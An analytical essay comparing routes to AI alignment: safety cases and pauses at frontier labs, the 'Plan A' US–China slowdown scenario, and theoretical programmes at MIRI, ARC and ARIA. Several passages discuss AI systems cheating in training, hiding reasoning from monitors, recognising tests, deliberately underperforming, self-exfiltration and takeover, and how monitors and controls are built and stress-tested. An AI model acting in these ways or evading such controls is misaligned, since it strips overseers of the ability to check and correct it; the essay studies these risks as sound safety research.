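Somebody has to decide at each stage whether the evidence is good enough to continue. Other safety-critical industries use safety cases for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The check would then come earlier than deployment, because an agent can cause harm during training.

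Under the guidelines, developers would avoid rewarding models for cheating and would penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they would also track whether a model recognises tests, with set thresholds for blocking it. Automated graders would not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training would not teach it to hide its intentions from monitors that read the reasoning. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior managers would review each safety case and that any one of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews.

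Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. OpenAI acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

OpenAI concedes that it will be difficult to make these documents as rigorous as the aviation and nuclear power documents they are modeled on. Anthropic expects researchers' understanding of early AGI to be closer to today's machine learning engineering than to aerospace engineering, and the bumpers proposal largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety. A safety case for an AI model will therefore consist mostly of test results and share the tests' weaknesses. Writing it down would still help, because a reviewer could see which claims lacked evidence. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts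 that OpenAI's version would be enough, but thinks full implementation would be "miles ahead" of existing practice. However, the managers with a veto all work for the company and would have to use it against a project their colleagues want to finish.

### Objections to the route

Critics of this approach fear faults that appear only once a system is too strong to correct. Karnofsky and other defenders reply that developers need only one trustworthy generation of roughly human ability. At that level, people can still check some of the system's work, and it would struggle to deceive them on every test at once. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that experiments are useless, but it doesn't show that a few months are enough. According to a summary of his interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three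 months, and he doesn't expect anyone to solve it in time. If he is right, the same kind of experiments might succeed given more years.

The plans also depend on many conditions all holding. Besides his two minimum requirements, Hobbhahn hopes for company leaders who would really use their first highly capable AI for safety research, sufficiently good international governance and no war that diverts resources from it. If a plan has six independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all hold is about 26%. He also noticed a tension in his assumptions, since a company that refuses to pause for more than three months may also refuse to pay extra for models whose reasoning humans can read.

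The arithmetic is too pessimistic where conditions tend to hold or fail together. A company that takes security seriously is probably more willing to pause as well. Many of the technical measures also back each other up, so one bumper can fail without ruining the plan. But nothing in the plan makes up for a leading company that won't stop, or for stolen weights, which would wipe out the lead that was supposed to give the company time to pause.

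Rivals may also not wait, which gives a company that fears being overtaken a reason to shorten its pause or skip it. One option in the roadmap is for the leader to stop anyway, let others overtake it, put all its resources into safety research and give the results away. This would also show governments how worried the company was. Greenblatt and his co-author call this option "self-immolation" and expect chief executives to resist it strongly. Competitors might also fail to apply the methods they were given.

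### Whether a leader will give up its lead

Two leading companies delayed model development in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). No incident had forced the delay.

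Anthropic also adopted a small version of the roadmap's pause. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research into more capable ones, but it can use the model for safety research during that time. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one, and that the company decides for itself what counts as safety research. The article accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But it kept releasing products during the autumn. The delay is fair evidence that a leader will voluntarily give up some weeks, but much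 weaker evidence that a company would give up most of its lead when its AI could automate research and the commercial reward for continuing would be greatest.

Amodei hopes competition will spread good practices. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then usually take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this plausible but points out that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. Recruitment may well spread a new kind of test from one company to another, but a company that copied a pause of several months would lose far more than it could hope to gain in recruits.

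At a minimum, this route needs one company willing to stop and a lead of some months over every rival, including any that could steal its model. The rivals don't have to agree to anything. A company with a 12-month lead could pause for nine months and keep three for the period after the handoff. A one-month lead would run out before the end of a delay as long as Anthropic's six-week one. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An American leader's closest rival is therefore usually another American company, and a pause that preserves some of the lead might last only weeks. The US government could lengthen the pause to perhaps half a year by holding back the other American developers, but the route would then need a government's agreement as well as a company's.

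## A decade of slower development under a US–China deal

The AI Futures Project considers half a year far too short. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. This route requires a ten-year delay and coordination between the two countries. The argument for it is that alignment is probably solvable, but only with years of work.

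Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Brendan Halstead wrote the scenario for the AI Futures Project. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo wants the delay to give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and to solve the problems it brings. Those problems include misaligned AI, a seizure of power by a few people, war between great powers and mass unemployment.

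*Plan A* recommends this course but doesn't predict it. Its authors' guesses at the chance that governments will do something like it range from about 5% to 20%, Kokotajlo says in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the US makes only good decisions in the story, while other countries act as they plausibly would and try to thwart the US when they have reason to. The scenario can therefore help readers judge whether China would accept such a deal, but it gives no reason to expect the US to offer one.

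### The schedule

Alexander and Kokotajlo describe roughly this course of events:

| When | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | AI keeps improving and becomes the main issue in the US presidential election |
| About 2029–2030 | The president makes a deal with China, and both countries set up the monitoring it needs |
| Early 2030s | Companies train better models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together |
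| Mid-2030s | AI reaches the level of top human experts, and both countries stop raising the ceiling |
| Until about 2040 | These expert-level systems work on alignment |
| About 2040 | Handoff, and soon afterwards superintelligence |

Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training and selling models while the ceiling rises, and people everywhere can use them. Each country regulates its own companies and can inspect the other's data centres. Other countries with large AI programmes or a role in making chips join later.

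Kokotajlo says that without the deal, AI would have reached top-expert level in 2030. About half of the ten years therefore comes from slower development and half from a complete stop. If the deal took effect in 2029, when expert-level AI was one year away at full speed, reaching that level in 2035 would mean working at about a sixth of full speed.

The ceiling limits how capable AI systems are but not how many can run, so life would still feel fast. Kokotajlo compares expert-level AI to a human population that doubles once or twice a year. The economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments later cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a "citizens' dividend" supports the rest.

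Under the limited handoff Alexander describes, humans still decide policy, but aligned AI systems get the final say over things like nuclear missiles so that they can refuse an order that is part of a coup. Building superintelligence is a separate decision that must meet a higher standard. In the scenario, it follows the handoff quickly for the sake of the story, but Alexander thinks that if the AI systems asked to wait until 2100 to be sure, humans should let them.

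The scenario's early dates look doubtful. In it, AI has not automated coding by 2028, but Kokotajlo said in July 2026 that he expected events to move somewhat faster. His median date for the full automation of AI research was at the time the end of 2028, before the president who makes the deal in the scenario would take office. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2027 and the work took until 2040, the required delay would be 13 years instead of ten.

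The deal would then have to come earlier and probably in a rougher form. *Total research transparency would be nice* points out that the scenario describes a crude, rushed stopgap that grows into a proper system. Kokotajlo has also come to think that the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. That could start sooner because it needs only one government at first.

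### Four principles

The deal's first principle is to gain time. Governments would ban rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research and hold progress to roughly the pace of the past couple of decades.

The second principle, total research transparency, would require developers to publish what happens in the data centres where they train frontier models, including designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Customers' conversations would stay private, and developers would not have to release the finished model weights. Outside scientists could find faults sooner, and rivals would have a motive to look for them. Publication would also make it harder for a chief executive or a president to train a secret loyalty into a model, and easier for each country to check whether the other was keeping the deal. If full publication proved politically impossible, Kokotajlo would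 settle for several independent auditors with access to the underlying records, although everyone else would then have to trust the auditors.

The third principle is to spread AI widely. This would mostly happen by itself, since companies in many countries could catch up if the leaders were neither racing ahead nor keeping secrets. The purpose is to prevent any one person or company from having the only large army of highly capable AIs, because whoever had it might end up with power over everything else. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that spreading AI and publishing research would be enough to stop a determined would-be dictator.

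The last principle, reversibility, addresses a risk created by the deal itself. The world would keep building chips during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, developers might race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. That race could be faster than it would have been without a deal. The proposal therefore calls for each side to be able to destroy what the other has built since the deal began. Kokotajlo suggests kill switches under the rival's control, or putting American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack could be bloodless and less likely to start a world war. When a commenter objected that Mongolia has too little electricity, the AI Futures Project replied that new power stations would be built too.

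Reversibility is also why the plan favours AI progress from more chips over progress from better algorithms. A government can destroy a data centre, but nobody can undo the discovery of an algorithm.

### What the ten years are for

Kokotajlo describes alignment work that begins with experiments and ends with theory. Developers would first build strong controls around AI systems they don't yet trust, with several AIs from different companies watching everything each system does. Testers would train other AIs to evade these monitors, then fix any weaknesses they find. Alexander adds that the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that a model would need decades to copy itself out.

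These controls depend on human experts being able to tell good work from bad, so they would not contain a superintelligence. The capability ceiling is therefore set at the level of top human experts. One commenter could not believe that people would still be in charge after ten years alongside millions of such systems. An author replied that if control didn't work at that level, development should halt at a lower one.

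Kokotajlo expects the controlled systems to turn out somewhat misaligned, perhaps dishonest at times. Researchers would then change the training, look inside the models and try again. Companies already work this way, but without a race they could also take precautions that make development slower or less efficient. They could remove training tasks that a model can complete only by cheating, since these probably teach it to cheat. They could also keep models that reason in readable text, even if models that reasoned in "neuralese", an internal code that humans can't read, were five times as efficient. Kokotajlo hopes that after a couple of years they would have systems that are honest as far as anyone can tell, though nobody could prove that these systems would stay honest in situations that no test had covered.

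Next, AI would do most of the theoretical work. Kokotajlo imagines a billion expert-level researchers thinking at 100 times human speed. They might develop new mathematics and new kinds of AI that they could prove would behave well. These AIs might no longer be pure neural networks. If a full proof were impossible, the researchers might still build a chain of trust, in which each trustworthy generation designs a better successor.

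People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long regarded alignment as extremely hard, expect the plan to fail before it gets that far. According to Kokotajlo, they think the humans in charge would approve systems that only seemed aligned, so the billion researchers would be untrustworthy from the start. The controls offer some protection, because people could still use results they could check themselves. But humans might find it very hard to check a proof about a completely new kind of mind, and at that point the plan relies most on the experiments having worked.

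The theoretical work also includes philosophy, since somebody has to decide what values an aligned AI should have. A commenter complained that the scenario never explains how its AIs become good at this. One of the authors agreed that it might be very difficult and wished the group had thought about it more carefully. The authors hope many people will work on the problem during the years the plan provides.

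Kokotajlo is not sure that a decade would be enough to solve alignment. He thinks it probably wouldn't be if humans did all the research, but he expects success if AI does most of it and governments carry out Plan A really well. Much of his doubt that anyone will solve alignment in time is therefore about whether governments will try. Even under Plan A, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. If something like the plan has a 5–20% chance of happening, as the authors estimate, the chance that governments follow it and avoid catastrophe is only about 4–17%.

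### Why neither one year nor fifty

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* notes that the company roadmap allows for a slowdown of several months, but Kokotajlo thinks the work will probably take more than a year. Developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and restart training with a different design. Five stops of six months each would add up to two and a half years. Safety measures also take time, and he doubts that anyone can build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed.

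This is a good argument that the delays will add up to more than a few months, but not that they will add up to ten years. The ten-year figure depends just as much on how long the authors think a deal can last. Alexander fears that an agreement to go slowly for fifty years would collapse, as arms control treaties have, and leave the world back where it started. A country might also use hidden chips to build dangerous AI, which the authors calculate would take somewhat more than a decade. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving until a university's computers could train a dangerous system, and inspectors could no longer find everyone capable of it. Alexander also worries about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that a well-aligned AI might prevent.

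Only the last of these reasons would still apply if a long delay worked. The others are reasons to expect it to fail, so someone with more faith in treaties could accept Kokotajlo's account of the work and still want thirty years to do it.

They also weaken one of the plan's safeguards. Under the plan, governments can keep AI at expert level for longer if alignment remains unsolved in 2040, but the risk of collapse or of a secret project would keep growing while they waited. The option to extend is therefore useful if researchers need another two or three years, but much less so if they need another thirty.

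### Critics who want a halt

Some critics think the plan lets AI advance much too far. One commenter wants to stop general capability research as soon as possible and let the AI of 2026 spread through the economy over the next 50 to 100 years. Kokotajlo himself says that even the spread of 2026 AI would transform the world about as much as the internet did.

Another commenter wants governments to destroy a large share of existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. If the agreement later failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which would give them time to negotiate another deal. An author conceded that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but pointed out that a secret project with 100,000 chips would give its owner a far greater advantage in a world that had given up most of its computing power.

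The authors sympathise with Plan S, the full shutdown, and Kokotajlo acknowledges that it would spare people much of the social upheaval. He still prefers Plan A because a new president could cancel either deal, and under Plan A the world would at least have made progress on alignment by then.

The commenter who wants to destroy the factories also doubts that regulators could slow research enough. In his example, an Indian company publishes too little about a new training method. The small American agency in charge is busy with complaints about bias and about an ocean data centre that is harming fish, and by the time it acts, several rivals have copied the method. He thinks such a system could at most halve the speed of progress. With one year's work left before expert-level AI, halving the speed would delay it by one year, but the scenario needs a delay of about five years from this stage.

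### Critics of open research

Publishing everything could help someone discover an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. A commenter who fears this instead wants security clearances for researchers, criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods, and Chinese and American officials permanently stationed in each other's laboratories.

The authors reply that companies will invest less in new algorithms if they have to give them away, and that the deal would restrict this research in other ways too. They also think secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant noted that if officials from both countries knew of a very efficient algorithm, each government could run it without the other finding out. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* adds that sudden leaps in AI design that need little computing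 power have been rare.

That record is reassuring for the early years of the deal, when humans would be doing most of the research. It is less reassuring for the late 2030s, when a billion expert-level AIs would be working on alignment, which by the plan's own account will probably produce some better algorithms as a side effect. According to a commenter who cites a podcast interview, Dean has also conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithms would have to come from regulation rather than from publication's effect on incentives. The plan therefore depends on regulators being much more effective than they appear in the story of the Indian company.

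### Critics of the politics

Some readers find China's part in the deal implausible. One commenter argued that the proposal conflates what is good for China with what is good for Xi Jinping and his circle, because ordinary Chinese people would become much richer under the deal while their leaders would lose power over them. Someone replied that the leaders' alternative is to lose the race to the US and risk losing power altogether, or even being killed. Alexander similarly argues that a country that is behind should welcome an enforced tie.

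This makes it harder to explain why the US would agree, since it would be giving up its lead. Kokotajlo answers that AI is dangerous to the country that owns it in a way that nuclear weapons are not. American AI systems might turn on Americans, and a president could use superintelligence to end American democracy. A US government that believed this would have good reason to sign. If it instead saw AI mainly as an economic and military asset, it would not, and by the same reasoning China would be wise to keep racing too.

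American companies would also have to give up their most valuable secrets. Kokotajlo doesn't expect them to do this willingly, but thinks the two governments could force them. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, much as the Americans and Soviets were during the Second World War, even as they spied on each other.

Another reader doubted that politicians would get through a document with so many strange ideas in it. Alexander answers that governments make big changes in a crisis, when they adopt whatever plausible plan is ready. He wants people to treat Plan A as a minimum and ask any politician with a different AI policy where it leads and whether that is any better.

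### Critics of any slowdown

Alexander takes seriously the view that holding back technology is usually a terrible idea, and says he had been in something like despair over it. He answers that even the plan's slower development would bring faster progress than its opponents hope for. He says people who want double-digit economic growth in the 2030s would get triple-digit growth, and people who want a cure for cancer by 2050 would get one by 2035. He admits that he is wrong about everything if AI will produce only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s.

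The pro-growth writer Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economic argument weak even if one accepts the technological one, so he is wary of policies based on it. Commenters raised more specific doubts about how quickly anyone could build the power stations, chip factories and robots. An author replied that these bottlenecks are real but not severe enough to prevent such growth.

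Alexander answers opponents of a slowdown by promising them abundance in return for waiting. That answer depends on the economy nearly doubling every year, though the case for spending ten years on alignment doesn't. If growth were much lower, opponents would be giving up more by waiting, and the dividend for people who had lost their jobs would be smaller. Voters might then turn against the deal long before 2040.

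## Solving alignment or ethics by theory first

Plan A leaves most of the theoretical work on alignment to AI systems, late in the slowdown. Some researchers want people to work out the theory before anyone builds superintelligence. One group is looking for mathematics that would show whether a powerful AI is safe, which may take anywhere from a few years to several decades. Another thinks humanity must also make progress on hard questions of ethics, which may take centuries, because an AI that does what people want can still cause a disaster if they want the wrong things.

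### What a theory would have to deliver

A theory of agents and goals would let developers draw conclusions about situations they can't safely test, such as when a system is strong enough to take over. It would need to define exactly what an agent is, what it means for an agent to have a goal, and when that goal stays the same as the agent learns. Researchers could then write "this system will not try to take control" as a mathematical statement. They might prove it, or at least support it with an argument as strong as those physicists accept.

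Will Petillo explains in his introduction to *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that anyone can join a discussion about whether a machine "wants" power, but everyday language makes the question so imprecise that the discussion ends in a clash of intuitions.

### Agent foundations

MIRI spent years on such definitions. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals (MIRI, 2024). One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI had turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the study of how an ideal reasoner would think and decide if it were part of the world it was reasoning about.

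Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose work MIRI has supported, runs a related programme called the learning-theoretic agenda. Her starting point is a weakness in standard probability theory, which assumes that one of the reasoner's hypotheses describes the world correctly. No real agent can count on this, since the world contains the agent and is more complicated than anything it can represent. In Kosoy's alternative, infra-Bayesianism, the agent works with a whole set *C* of probability distributions and picks the policy π with the best guaranteed result:

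choose π to maximise the minimum, over all *p* in *C*, of the expected reward

Suppose one button pays $1 with a probability somewhere between 40% and 80%, and another always pays 50 cents. The first button's average payout could be as low as 40 cents, so the agent presses the second.

Kosoy's concrete results are limits on regret, which measures how much an agent loses because it has to learn. If an agent that understood its situation from the start could guarantee an average reward of *V* per round, then after *T* rounds

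regret = *T* × *V* − reward actually collected

When regret grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Kosoy and a co-author developed a general framework for proving limits on regret when each decision comes with a set of possible probabilities. Kosoy values her earlier master's thesis, on a simpler problem of the same kind, mainly for increasing confidence that infra-Bayesianism is a workable approach.

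These theorems are about whether an agent can learn to do well by a given measure, but they don't ensure that the measure is right. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) addresses this with "Physicalist Superimitation", a still hypothetical procedure by which an AI would reliably learn its user's values and act on them. Kosoy continues the work at two small research organisations, CORAL and ALTER, while studying for a doctorate.

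Kosoy wants a theory of agents that is complete in the way information theory is, meaning that engineers could use it even though some problems remained open. She doesn't expect to reach aligned AI by making today's language-model agents safer. In an online discussion, another researcher doubted that a system built on explicit Bayesian principles could compete with large neural networks any time soon. If so, this route would still require coordination after the theory is finished, because companies would have to give up a more capable kind of AI for a safer one, and somebody would have to stop their rivals from keeping the more capable kind.

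### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) avoids that problem by trying to explain the neural networks that companies already train. It began by studying information that a model has internally but doesn't output. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, gives the example of a model trained to predict footage from a bank's security camera. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict normal footage even though it has internally detected the robbery. ARC wanted a way to make the model report the robbery. The visitor found the idea sensible but couldn't see what experiment it would lead to.

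ARC has since organised its work around a more concrete conjecture, the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that for any type of network, there is a "mechanistic" method that uses the network's inner structure to estimate its average behaviour at least as well as sampling does. Sampling means running the network on many inputs and assuming that the rest would look similar. It works badly for rare disasters, because if a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of catching it.

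One of ARC's researchers illustrates the difference in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) with a problem about prime factors. What fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰, roughly a billion, have an even number of them? Score each number +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose that someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 even cases and 480 odd ones, a total score of +40. Then

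sampling estimate of the average = 40 / 1,000 = 0.04

mechanistic estimate of the average = 40 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004

The sampler estimates that about 52% of all the numbers are even cases. The mechanistic estimator starts from the heuristic assumption that the two cases are equally common and that the numbers' scores are independent of one another. The 40 extra points then count only for the numbers checked, so its estimate stays almost exactly at 50%. Mathematicians have proved that the two cases are equally common, but not that the scores are independent. If the scores were not independent, ARC expects that somebody could find the reason and add it to the estimator.

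ARC's best result so far applies this thinking to random multilayer perceptrons, simple neural networks whose internal numbers are set at random. ARC's algorithm estimates a network's average output without running the network on sample inputs. It starts with the mean, the variance and similar summaries of the inputs, works out how the first layer changes them, and continues layer by layer to the output. For most such networks, it reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling.

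Unlike random models, real models have structure that training puts there, and a dangerous aim would be part of that structure. ARC assumes that every surprising behaviour has an explanation, and it hopes to collect these explanations during training and add them to its estimators. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Studying a finished network scrambled this way would be hopeless, but an observer who had watched its structure form might still understand it.

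If all this worked, developers could estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train it until the estimate was acceptably low. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, gives the example of a chess program that sometimes isn't trying to win. Its estimated chance of winning would fall in exactly the games where it wasn't trying, even though the estimate would never include a statement that it wasn't. Similarly, when a model attempts a takeover, the estimated chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should rise.

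ARC is still very far from explaining frontier models, which have trillions of parameters. Christiano says it can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining a collection of tiny ones, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters, would be a huge milestone. His *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes two bets behind the agenda. The first is that every behaviour of a network has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was, and he gives this less than even odds.

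Critics of the second bet ask how an automatic search could determine which patterns to explain generally and which to record as facts. In the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by David Matolcsi, a defender replies that the same objection could have been made to training. A network learns general rules about falling objects and memorises facts about Barack Obama without anyone specifying when to do which. The comparison makes the search seem less hopeless, though training has a clear score to improve and ARC is still looking for a comparable one.

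### Guaranteed-safe AI

A third programme relies more on checking what an AI produces than on understanding the AI. Its supporters want a mathematical model of the part of the world the AI will act in, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a certificate that the AI's proposal meets the specification. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this work since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme.

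One kind of certificate shows how the guarantee works. Suppose somebody finds a function *B* that gives every state of a system a number. The number is never negative, is at least 1 in every harmful state, and on average never rises from one step to the next. It follows that

probability of ever reaching a harmful state ≤ *B*(starting state)

If the function *B* is 0.001 at the start, the chance of harm is at most 0.1%, however long the system runs. Finding such a function for a power grid may be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier. An untrusted AI can therefore search for the function, and a small, trusted program can check it.

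The guarantee holds only for the model and the specification. If the model leaves out a way the grid can fail, or the specification omits a kind of harm, people can still get hurt even though the proof is valid. This problem is manageable for a grid. For a superintelligence acting in the whole world, the model would have to include how people respond to persuasion and what technologies the AI might invent, and the specification would have to define what counts as harm.

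The programme originally aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through "gatekeepers" that check such certificates. That would have required nearly every government with advanced AI developers to agree. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's revised thesis, that a timely international consensus has become less likely. The programme now focuses on tools for producing verified software and hardware, with cybersecurity as the first application, and is due to end in late 2027.

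Fast AI progress also changed the technical plan. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had intended to pay a team to train specialised AI, but came to expect that ordinary commercial models would soon be able to do the work. ARIA moved the £18 million for this strand into the tools. Dalrymple cites a project from about a decade ago in which DARPA, the American defence research agency, showed that formally verified software can be meaningfully secure. His leading idea for a demonstration is a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control.

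A secure power grid would make some attacks by people or AIs harder, but it wouldn't show that a superintelligence was aligned. The programme has therefore become more achievable by giving up much of its original claim to be a separate route to a good AI outcome. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment.

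### Why the work is slow

Much of the difficulty is finding the right concepts. ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", the central term in its agenda. It also hopes to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, which would help against both cheating and hidden aims, but nobody has managed to state this as a precise conjecture. AI systems that prove theorems can help once somebody has stated the theorem, but people are still trying to formulate it.

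The results also build on one another, which limits how much of the work can happen at once. ARC can ask academics in different fields to find estimators for different types of network, and it has opened a public contest to improve its existing algorithms. But its researchers can't use explanations of trained networks until they know how to write them down. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, it will also be years before they can test methods for choosing what to align a model *to*, because those methods depend on the rest of the programme.

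Very few people do this work. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that between one and ten people work full-time on ARC's approach. Working out what to align a model to requires someone who understands both ARC's mathematics and the wider field, and *A Mike's-Eye View* suggests that hardly anyone does. The shortage isn't always a sign of difficulty, though. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, for a related programme, describes its problems as very tractable but says few people work on them. More funding and training might speed up that kind of work considerably, but help less with the parts that depend on an idea no one has had yet.

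### MIRI's turn from research to a halt

MIRI's experience gives the strongest reason for pessimism. In 2017 it began a more engineering-heavy research effort, and by the end of 2020 its leaders concluded that the effort had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI began prioritizing policy and public communication, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It still does some alignment research, but it doubts the work can succeed unless governments provide more time.

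MIRI turned to policy work after it lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because new language models were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also found the public and politicians more willing to listen than it had thought. MIRI still considered policy work very unlikely to succeed, but thought every other plan was worse. However, Lisa Thiergart, who worked on the update, thought research remained MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term.

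The word "decades" comes from a later document, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), in which MIRI's Technical Governance Team writes that reaching the necessary understanding could be extraordinarily difficult, "potentially requiring decades of dedicated research". The team was speaking for itself and not for all of MIRI, which has since drafted a treaty for a halt. The halt in the team's plan would last until researchers have justified confidence that development can resume without a catastrophe, so nearly all states would have to keep to an agreement without knowing how long it would last.

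Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another of MIRI's leaders, go further. They think humanity should make people smarter before attempting alignment. In their view, more years of the same research by the same kinds of people might not be enough.

A reader of MIRI's update was more hopeful, and thought that researchers might solve the technical problem of alignment within ten years. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had tried an original approach, many with similar assumptions, and drew a comparison with physics. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light, because they all shared the wrong idea of space and time. Progress was quick once Einstein replaced that idea. MIRI's failure is good evidence that its own approaches were hard, but with so few attempts it is weak evidence about approaches nobody has tried. The physics comparison has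 a weakness too, since people remember problems that were suddenly solved better than those that never were.

### Whether theory needs decades

People who run theoretical programmes generally don't claim to need decades. Their statements about time cover quite different things:

| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | About a 10% chance before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete | ARC's most ambitious goals |
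| Christiano | A significant chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months | Whether ARC's approach has failed, if it does fail |
| Kosoy | More likely than not within a decade, in an earlier comment | A fairly good theory of deep learning |
| Ammann | Late 2027 | The end of ARIA's programme, with no claim about superintelligence |
| MIRI's Technical Governance Team | Potentially decades | The understanding needed to end a halt safely |

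None of these is a forecast of when anyone will finish a theory of alignment. Kosoy has also said that humanity probably has more than 15 years, but that was a guess about when dangerous AI will arrive, not about how long her work will take. She added that nobody was likely to make a real difference to the risk within two years by any method. Critics who assume that theory will take decades are therefore making their own estimate, because the theorists haven't given one.

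The theorists' own record supports the critics to some extent. In an older post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC divided its plan into three challenges and predicted significant progress on two of them within six months. One was to define heuristic explanations precisely. The other was to check whether a particular behaviour happened because of a particular explanation, but ARC has now put that problem aside for lack of a precise conjecture. However, Eric Neyman of ARC wrote that its progress in 2025 was the fastest he had seen since he first worked there in 2022. From this record, it seems reasonable to guess that a full theory will take a decade or more, with a small chance of a much earlier breakthrough.

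Christiano's plan relies on that small chance. He doubts that governments could delay uncontrollable AI by four years even after dramatic evidence of danger, so he regards ARC as a backup that has to be ready in advance. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control stop working before AI is broadly superhuman. In that case, he expects the other safety measures to give people months or years, which they would spend dealing with one emergency after another. He also thinks there is little reason to wait and see how today's methods fail, because a model that hacks a website to get a better score and one that tries to take over a government could be doing the same thing at different levels of ability.

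This version of the theoretical route requires no delay, and it requires nobody's agreement until a company has to use the results, but it has a roughly 90% chance of missing the most ambitious goals. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would lower takeover risk by only a couple of percent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He also concedes that existing methods may be good enough in principle and that companies may still fail because they apply them badly, a problem that a new theory would do little to solve. He considers this one of the main arguments against the project.

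*Relying* on theory requires much more. A ten-year programme would fit within the decade that Plan A tries to provide, even if the default date is 2027, but a 30-year programme would need the kind of halt MIRI wants.

Theory can also be useful long before it is complete. ARC rejects an alignment method once its researchers can think of a plausible way for it to fail, so they can rule out many ideas without running experiments. They accept that they may miss methods that would work on real networks. The UK AI Security Institute wants theorists to work out which training choices make a model more likely to be helpful or deceptive, so that developers know what to try. Dalrymple expects proof-checking tools to help with training, because a model can cheat on a set of test cases much more easily than it can fake a proof that covers every case.

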